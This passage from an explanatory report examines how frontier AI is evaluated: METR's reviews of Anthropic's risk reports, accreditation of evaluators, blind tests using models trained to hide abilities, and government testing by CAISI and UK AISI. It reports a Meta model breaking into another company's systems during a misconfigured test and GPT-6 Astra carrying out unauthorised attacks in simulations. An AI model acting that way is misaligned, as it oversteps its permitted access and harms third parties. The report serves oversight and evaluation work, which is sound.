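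METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether sixteen people each put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

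Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for the employees whose answers suggested less risk. METR had no evidence of strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

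Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but it had counted one missing answer as a no. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

METR also thought the argument had a gap, because a model might speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could be extremely fast even if people still chose the direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

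Yet METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence outside Anthropic's original report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of science. METR wrote that on the evidence in the original report alone it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. This explanation was useful because a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have thought the survey much better evidence than it was.

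The direct effects were small. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review that dropped one significant criticism and one minor one. It published both versions and told readers to prefer the original. METR also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and finer answer choices, and suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms.

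Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had a new threshold for automated AI research and revised rules on redaction and review. By then, Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its research, which is closer to METR's concern than whether a model could replace one junior employee. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic had other reasons to revisit the question as its models improved.

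The review took nine weeks. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

#### The reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. The first concerned misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review began before Anthropic announced its new terms, so Anthropic could still veto it or remove parts of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

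On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement seems to have been about how to report a speed-up close to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two so far. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated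 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but did not show how close that guess was to the threshold. Outsiders could not have known this without an evaluator who had read both versions. The episode is fairly good evidence that a developer's chosen evaluator can get a result published even when it embarrasses the developer, at least mildly.

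#### Redactions

METR published a longer study of the same question on the same day. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it estimated a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

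The history of Anthropic's control over METR's text is rather surprising:

| METR's work | Published in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | 8 May | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report on misalignment | 20 October | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
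| Study of how far AI speeds up research | 5 November | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted far more after it had given up its veto, most likely because METR had seen far more. An evaluator that sees only a written report has few secrets to reveal, while one that has studied the company's best internal data can hardly explain its reasoning without revealing some. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how free an evaluator is, since a long report without redactions may mean only that the evaluator saw nothing the company wanted to keep secret.

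METR may say when Anthropic has removed something and whether its findings depended on it, which helps readers know how much they are taking on trust. In this case they were taking a lot on trust, because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but no other expert outside the company can check it.

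### What if a developer withdraws access?

One objection to this view is that a developer can withdraw or reduce the access it grants. It could end an agreement after a damaging report. Less visibly, it could answer questions more slowly, narrow the scope of the next evaluation, or give the evaluator five days with a model instead of the previous ten. An evaluator that expects this may soften its criticism without being asked.

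METR is better protected than most evaluators because it takes no money from frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic or OpenAI shut it out, METR would lose access but could still pay its staff, while a commercial auditor would lose both access and its fee.

The developers' reply rests partly on principle. The accord's signatories called the controls and audits critical to a safe future and said they were committed to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Developers can also point out that access at Anthropic has widened over the past year and that OpenAI has moved the same way. Withdrawing access would also draw public questions, since Anthropic has announced that METR has six people inside the company. Investors who had read the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"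 in Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public would want to know why the examiners had left.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a sudden break, but a weaker one to the fear of gradual narrowing, which outsiders cannot easily see. It also does nothing about developers that never let outside evaluators in. Careless companies may be the least likely to invite an evaluator, because they have the most to fear from one. Between October 2025 and November 2026, all the reviews and tests of individual companies on METR's list concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta at least took part in the joint study, unlike some other signatories of the accord.

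The record does not yet include a really hard case. METR has told Anthropic that its survey was poor and that it had plausibly crossed a warning line, but both times METR agreed that the risk was low. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to release would put far more money at stake, and nobody knows whether a developer would keep welcoming the evaluator that made it. Developers could make their reply more convincing by signing evaluators for fixed terms of several years, promising long notice before any cut in access, and letting evaluators tell the public about any cut. None of this would need a new law, and developers would still choose their own evaluators.

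## The view that evaluators should be accredited, and how accreditation could work

Under the White House accord, a developer can hire any auditor, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it hired a good one. Supporters of accreditation want someone to vet the evaluators first. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says accreditation is the first thing he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Even a very large company that wants an AI evaluation tends to call one of a few well-known evaluators.

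Rival developers also have difficulty agreeing on a shared auditor, because each would like one that is lenient with its own models. A public list of accredited evaluators would give them a neutral place to start.

### Regulatory markets

Most supporters want private evaluators under public supervision. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete over how to meet them. A developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which.

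Suppose the government decides that no model may give a novice real help in making a pathogen. One private regulator might test every model before release, while another might watch how customers use the models and step in when it sees something alarming. The government would check whether each approach worked and withdraw a regulator's licence if its approach allowed too much of this help.

Dean Ball's 2025 paper on the private governance of frontier AI proposes that developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar arrangement in which a government licenses private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet publicly set safety goals.

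Brundage and colleagues borrow more from accountancy. They want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors". They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

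The case for private evaluators is mostly about skill and speed. A private firm can pay engineers as much as a developer would, and it can change its methods without waiting for a new regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation expects a licensed market to attract engineers from the big AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes.

Competition improves quality only if customers want quality, though. A developer that can choose among ten licensed evaluators may well choose the most lenient, so the supervisor has to notice which ones are lenient. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks each evaluator would build up a track record. Track records would work for common failures, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice, but they work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a careless evaluator passes models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and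 a careful one passes models that carry a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless evaluator has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one about a 99% chance. The supervisor can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record and has to test the evaluators directly.

### The existing chain of trust

Other industries already have a system for this. It rests on standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC:

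| Standard | Who must meet it | What it could cover in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Whether a national body is fit to judge AI evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Whether an evaluator's tests of a model are valid and repeatable |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Whether a certifier can properly declare that a model meets a safety standard |
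| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Whether a certifier can properly judge how a developer runs its safety work |

The chain works in this order:

1. Experts agree on a standard that sets out what the product or company must do, or how to test it.
2. An accreditation body that meets ISO/IEC 17011 examines laboratories and certifiers, and accredits each for stated kinds of work.
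3. The accredited laboratory or certifier examines a company or its product and issues a report or certificate.
4. The company shows the result to customers and regulators, who can look up the evaluator's accreditation.
5. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

The last step allows a German buyer to accept a Korean laboratory's report without repeating the test. A developer that sells the same model in a hundred countries would benefit a lot from this. Governments might still refuse to rely on foreign evaluators for weapons-related tests, where the questions may be secret.

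A licence is a government's permission to do the work, which makes it different from accreditation. A law can link the two by licensing only accredited evaluators.

The main weakness in accrediting evaluators of frontier AI is that nobody has agreed on a method for measuring a model's dangerous abilities. An accreditation body can check that a laboratory follows a method, but the method has to exist first. Singapore has proposed a standard that would provide part of it, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Even with a good method, somebody would have to decide what score is too dangerous.

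#### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that companies are most likely to mention, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for these certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In its account of a British government roadmap, the law firm Burges Salmon noted that existing AI assurance certifications had no UKAS accreditation.

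A certificate of this kind is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A developer's procedures might require a biological weapons test before each release, a signed record of the result and a meeting to discuss it. The certifier could find all the records and minutes in order even if the test were just fifty multiple-choice questions from a textbook, which barely test whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. The developer would deserve its certificate but could still release a dangerous model. Certification would at least expose a company where nobody is responsible for the test, or where managers skip it when they are in a hurry.

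### Taking one evaluator through accreditation

An accreditation body would have to accredit evaluators as testing laboratories, one kind of test at a time, to learn about the model itself. Suppose an imaginary evaluator, Alder, wants accreditation to test whether language models can help with biological weapons. The steps below are adapted from those for ordinary laboratories.

Alder first applies for accreditation with a precise scope. It will test whether a model gives someone with an undergraduate knowledge of biology substantial help in obtaining, growing or spreading a dangerous pathogen, compared with what that person could do with the internet alone. The scope leaves out chemical weapons, hacking and specialised models that design proteins, so Alder can't put the accreditation mark on a later report about a model's hacking ability.

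The assessors then look at Alder's staff. They want at least one person who has worked with dangerous pathogens and another who is skilled at drawing out models' hidden abilities, with a deputy for each. Brown complains that evaluators' online profiles "sound amazing" but don't show whether the evaluators have done the work, so the assessors set practical exercises as well as reading CVs. If the pathogen specialist resigns, Alder must tell the accreditation body, which may narrow the scope of Alder's accreditation until Alder finds a replacement.

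To manage conflicts of interest, staff declare any shares in developers, consulting work for them, job offers from them and close relatives who work for them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Alder may not test a model whose biological safeguards it helped to design. It must also disclose who pays it, although disclosure alone may not make it independent.

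#### Security

To find out the worst a model could do, Alder needs access to a version without the usual safeguards, which criminals and foreign governments would also like to have. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the dangers of giving evaluators such access. It draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials.

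The risks depend on how much access an evaluator has. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access shows some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. Alder can do most of its work with black-box access to a model whose safeguards are off, so an assessor who found the weights on Alder's servers would ask Alder to explain why it had them.

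METR's two security incidents in 2026 show what else the assessors should look for. METR (2026) explains that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to reach public models. Over the next three weeks the attacker used up model credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice sooner because its own evaluations also use enormous amounts of credits, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill.

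In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models scanned METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, one of METR's public services accidentally let outsiders query a database that was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive results. After a tip-off, METR shut down most of its public services, but it restored this one a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found the bug, and METR believes the attackers never did.

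METR had stricter security than many small organisations. It had already limited logins to approved devices and let researchers see transcripts only from models they were authorised to study. It also had a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, but that covers the design of an organisation's controls at one date. A researcher can undermine good controls with one unofficial server, so Alder's assessors should hire people to attack its systems more than once. METR's candour helped other evaluators, who can now check for the same mistakes. An accreditation body should not punish evaluators so heavily for admitting near misses that they stop admitting them.

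Alder must also keep the models it tests contained. In August 2026, Meta said that Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access by misconfiguring an evaluation. The model then broke into another company's systems, according to a news report quoted in Willison (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

#### The blind test

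A blind proficiency test is the best evidence of whether Alder can do the job. The accreditation body takes copies of an ordinary model and trains some of them in an unpublished procedure for growing a harmless microbe. It trains some of those to reveal the procedure only when a tester pushes hard. Alder receives all the copies without being told how many were trained in the procedure, and must identify which ones were. Because the microbe is harmless, the accreditation body can run the test without building a model that helps people make weapons.

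A small test would give little evidence of an evaluator's reliability. With eight such models, an evaluator that misses one in five would still have about a 17% chance (0.8^8) of finding them all. To be 95% confident that Alder misses fewer than one in ten, the body would need to see it find all 29 models in a test of 29, because an evaluator that misses exactly one in ten would find all 29 only about 5% of the time.

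False alarms are harder to measure. In the example of five developers with a joint pausing agreement, the evaluator needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than this, Alder would have to test about 750 harmless models without a false alarm. Few accreditation bodies could afford that many tests, so a newly accredited evaluator would probably be fit to advise developers some time before it was fit to trigger a pause by all of them.

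The blind test also has a weakness that more copies won't fix. An ability the accreditation body recently planted in a model may be easier to find than one a model picked up while training on much of the internet.

#### After the blind test

The assessors then watch Alder test a real model for a developer that has agreed to it. They check whether Alder's staff give up too early, whether the developer's employees steer them, and whether the findings get softer between the first and last drafts. This gives some idea of how an evaluator behaves with a customer, which a blind test of its ability doesn't show. Because people behave better when watched, the assessors should also review a few old files chosen at random.

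If Alder passes, the accreditor begins surveillance. Ordinary accreditation can allow up to five years between full assessments, which is far too long for AI. Yearly renewal with a fresh set of blind models and a visit at short notice would be better.

Anyone can complain, including a developer that thinks Alder failed its model unfairly, or an Alder employee whose manager removed a finding. Alder investigates first. If the complainant is still unhappy, the accreditation body reads the confidential file and can bring in an outside expert.

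Suppose that in its second year Alder misses three of ten planted abilities. The accreditation body publicly suspends it and asks for new tests of any models Alder recently passed that are still in use. If Alder is the mutual auditor for five developers, all five lose their auditor at once. An agreement between rivals should therefore name a second accredited evaluator in advance.

### AI Assurance Levels

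Accreditation would show that Alder can do one kind of test. A customer also needs to know how deeply an evaluator looked at a particular developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this, and estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty":

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it does | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Runs its own tests for a few weeks or months and interviews key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
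| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, training and testing logs, records of decisions, past incidents | Repeats some of the developer's tests, checks that the audited model is the one in use, and interviews staff across the company, over months | Problems outside its samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Everything, including all models and relevant internal messages | Monitors the company for years and reviews big decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
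| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident records across the computing hardware | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an evaluator might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-4, it could confirm whether a developer had kept to agreed limits, even if the developer was trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envisage using this level for agreements as demanding as one between the United States and China.

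They recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 with heavy investment. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 look like AAL-1 at most. Its work inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, at least in what METR's staff can see.

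By the definitions, though, nobody can fully deliver AAL-2 yet. It calls for an accredited evaluator, and no body accredits evaluators of frontier developers.

An agreement to pause between rivals who distrust each other would need something like AAL-3. An evaluator at AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, but a developer that could lose billions if its model fails has a strong reason to hide the model. The methods are a bigger obstacle than the money. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today, while a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could buy a $5 million audit every year for about 0.15% of that.

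Even a deep audit can go out of date quickly. For example, a developer might give a system access to new tools a month after an evaluator tests it. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

### Real schemes and bills

Existing schemes mostly cover applications, which are products built on top of models. Schemes to license or register evaluators of frontier developers are still proposals.

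| Scheme | Who approves evaluators | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | AI Verify Foundation | Running, with five firms accredited in October | No, only generative AI applications |
| CREST's accreditation for AI security testing | CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit | Open to applicants | Mostly products that use language models |
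| EU notified bodies | National authorities | In law | No, only certain high-risk systems |
| California's SB 813 | State attorney general, in the original version | Apparently never became law | It could have |
| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | Before a House committee when last reported, in September | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody, as evaluators vouch for themselves | Leaked in October, with revisions promised | Yes |

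#### Singapore, CREST and the European Union

Singapore's programme is the closest working example. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's infocomm regulator, checks a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. PwC Singapore, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and AIDX Tech were the first five firms to gain accreditation (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). Each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026), so the scheme already uses the narrow scopes that Alder would need.

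The Foundation warns customers that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover changes made afterwards. But it also introduces accredited firms to possible customers and asks the firms to commit to doing business in Singapore. Because the Foundation wants the testing industry to grow, it may be slow to suspend one of the first five accredited firms.

CREST's scheme is for firms that test the security of generative AI. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, it covers weaknesses that conventional security testers may never have encountered, such as hidden instructions that take over a chatbot.

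The European Union's AI Act uses an older system of notified bodies, private organisations that check certain products before sale. National authorities designate these organisations and notify the European Commission of them. Under the Act, they examine some high-risk systems, such as AI inside medical devices. A separate part of the Act covers frontier models, which developers evaluate themselves under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. Hurel and colleagues also distinguish outside evaluations of frontier models from notified bodies' checks on finished systems. The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties that would create work for these bodies.

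#### From SB 813 to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled the bargain that Ball and Fathom describe. In the original version, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. The bill does not seem to have passed. Illinois took a different approach. In June 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the state's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits.

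The idea of licensed verifiers has since moved to Congress. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create two kinds of examination:

- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. This auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence.
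- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

An applicant for a licence would send the Commerce Department a plan covering its methods, staff and subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. An under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, ignored its plan or fell behind the technology. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

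These verifiers would have powers that METR has had to negotiate. A developer would have to show them unredacted records on request, and they would have to report any limits on their access. They would send reports to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

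The bill has two weaknesses as an accreditation scheme. The first is that the verifier must judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Alder could pass every blind test and still be no better than anyone else at weighing faster cancer research against a small chance of a pandemic. That judgement is largely political, and it would be better for the government to set the threshold and leave the verifier to measure whether a model crosses it.

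The other weakness is the protection from lawsuits. Fathom argues that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the market, and it is probably right. But under the bill, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would not be liable, so almost the only deterrent to carelessness would be the threat of losing its licence. Brundage and colleagues would make legal protection depend on following good practice, which seems better.

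The scheme would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first verifier got its licence that December, developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then must be reintroduced.

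#### Anthropic's draft

The draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress would also require outside evaluation, but evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of being licensed. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

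Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hadfield and Clark's licences were meant to prevent this danger, so it is odd that a draft from Clark's own company allows it.

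Registration is quick, and it doesn't shut out a capable small group that lacks the resources for a long application. NTIA, a US government agency, warned in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that very strict credentials could reduce the supply of evaluators. Hashim also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including on developers' security and the risks of automated AI research.

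An evaluator's promise that it is competent adds little to what a customer already knows, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to criticism by saying it would rewrite the wording on state laws. A further modest change would let the Commerce Department start with a register of evaluators and add blind tests and suspensions once it had worked out how to run them.

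## The view that government agencies should do the testing

A government could examine the models itself instead of registering or licensing private evaluators. American car safety partly works this way. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. Supporters of public testing want a similar system for AI developers.

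### The case for public testers

Access to classified information is probably the best reason to involve a government. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the correct answer, which may be classified. A government weapons scientist could tell whether an answer that sounds expert to a private evaluator is right. An intelligence agency also knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new.

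A government agency doesn't need fees from the developer, and its scientists earn the same salary whether a model passes or fails. METR also avoids fees, but it relies on donors, who can stop giving.

An agreed pause would lower the risk of catastrophe but deprive millions of people of products they want. Voters never chose METR or Apollo Research to make that trade-off, but they can vote out a government that makes it badly.

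A government can also act on what it finds. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, while a government could issue a legal order that binds every developer in the country. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) thinks voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and wants the government to require incident reports and have the power to investigate serious cases.

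Jake Taylor, who set up the American government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capabilities of AI systems are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. He wants tests that are public, standardised and possible for outsiders to interpret. This is an argument for publishing tests more than for having government agencies run them, since a private evaluator could publish its tests and an agency could keep its own secret.

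### How CAISI works with developers

American government testing began under President Biden. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements promised it access to the companies' major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

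The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI and directed it towards standards and national security. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI plan. All five companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. In the autumn, CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

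Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To find out whether an ordinary customer could get the same help from a model, testers have to test it with its safeguards on.

Experts from other parts of government can join the tests through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. The government's main advantage over a private evaluator is that a biologist, a code-breaker and a weapons specialist can all examine the same model using classified information from their own fields.

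By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total is a poor measure of safety because it counts evaluations regardless of what they found. However, Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes have found problems that developers then dealt with.

#### What the public can see

The administration has not disclosed the detailed terms of the agreements, and TRAINS has not said which benchmarks it will use. CAISI has published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, based on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. In July 2026, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI has thus told the public more about these two Chinese models, whose developers have no announced agreement with it, than about the American models it sees before release.

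By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre has continued to work on methods. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, under a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

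CAISI has good reason to keep its questions on biological weapons secret. Publishing them might help someone make a weapon, and developers could train their models to do well on the test. But CAISI could safely publish the name of each released model it had tested, how long it had to test the model, whether the safeguards were on, and its overall conclusion. Without this information, a hospital choosing between two models cannot tell whether CAISI thought either of them dangerous.

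### UK AISI and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, also depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. AISI says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. It publishes much more than CAISI about individual models. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

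A government agency can also run the same tests on rival developers' models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a company, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Using the same tests makes the scores easier to compare than those from the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has to see the other's unreleased model.

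In December 2026, UK AISI published a check on one company's view of its own models. OpenAI rates models by how dangerous their abilities are, and its most serious rating is "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity, in OpenAI's definition, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world; or
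- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike in earlier tests of this kind, UK AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

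| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

UK AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about Zero Energy itself. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%.

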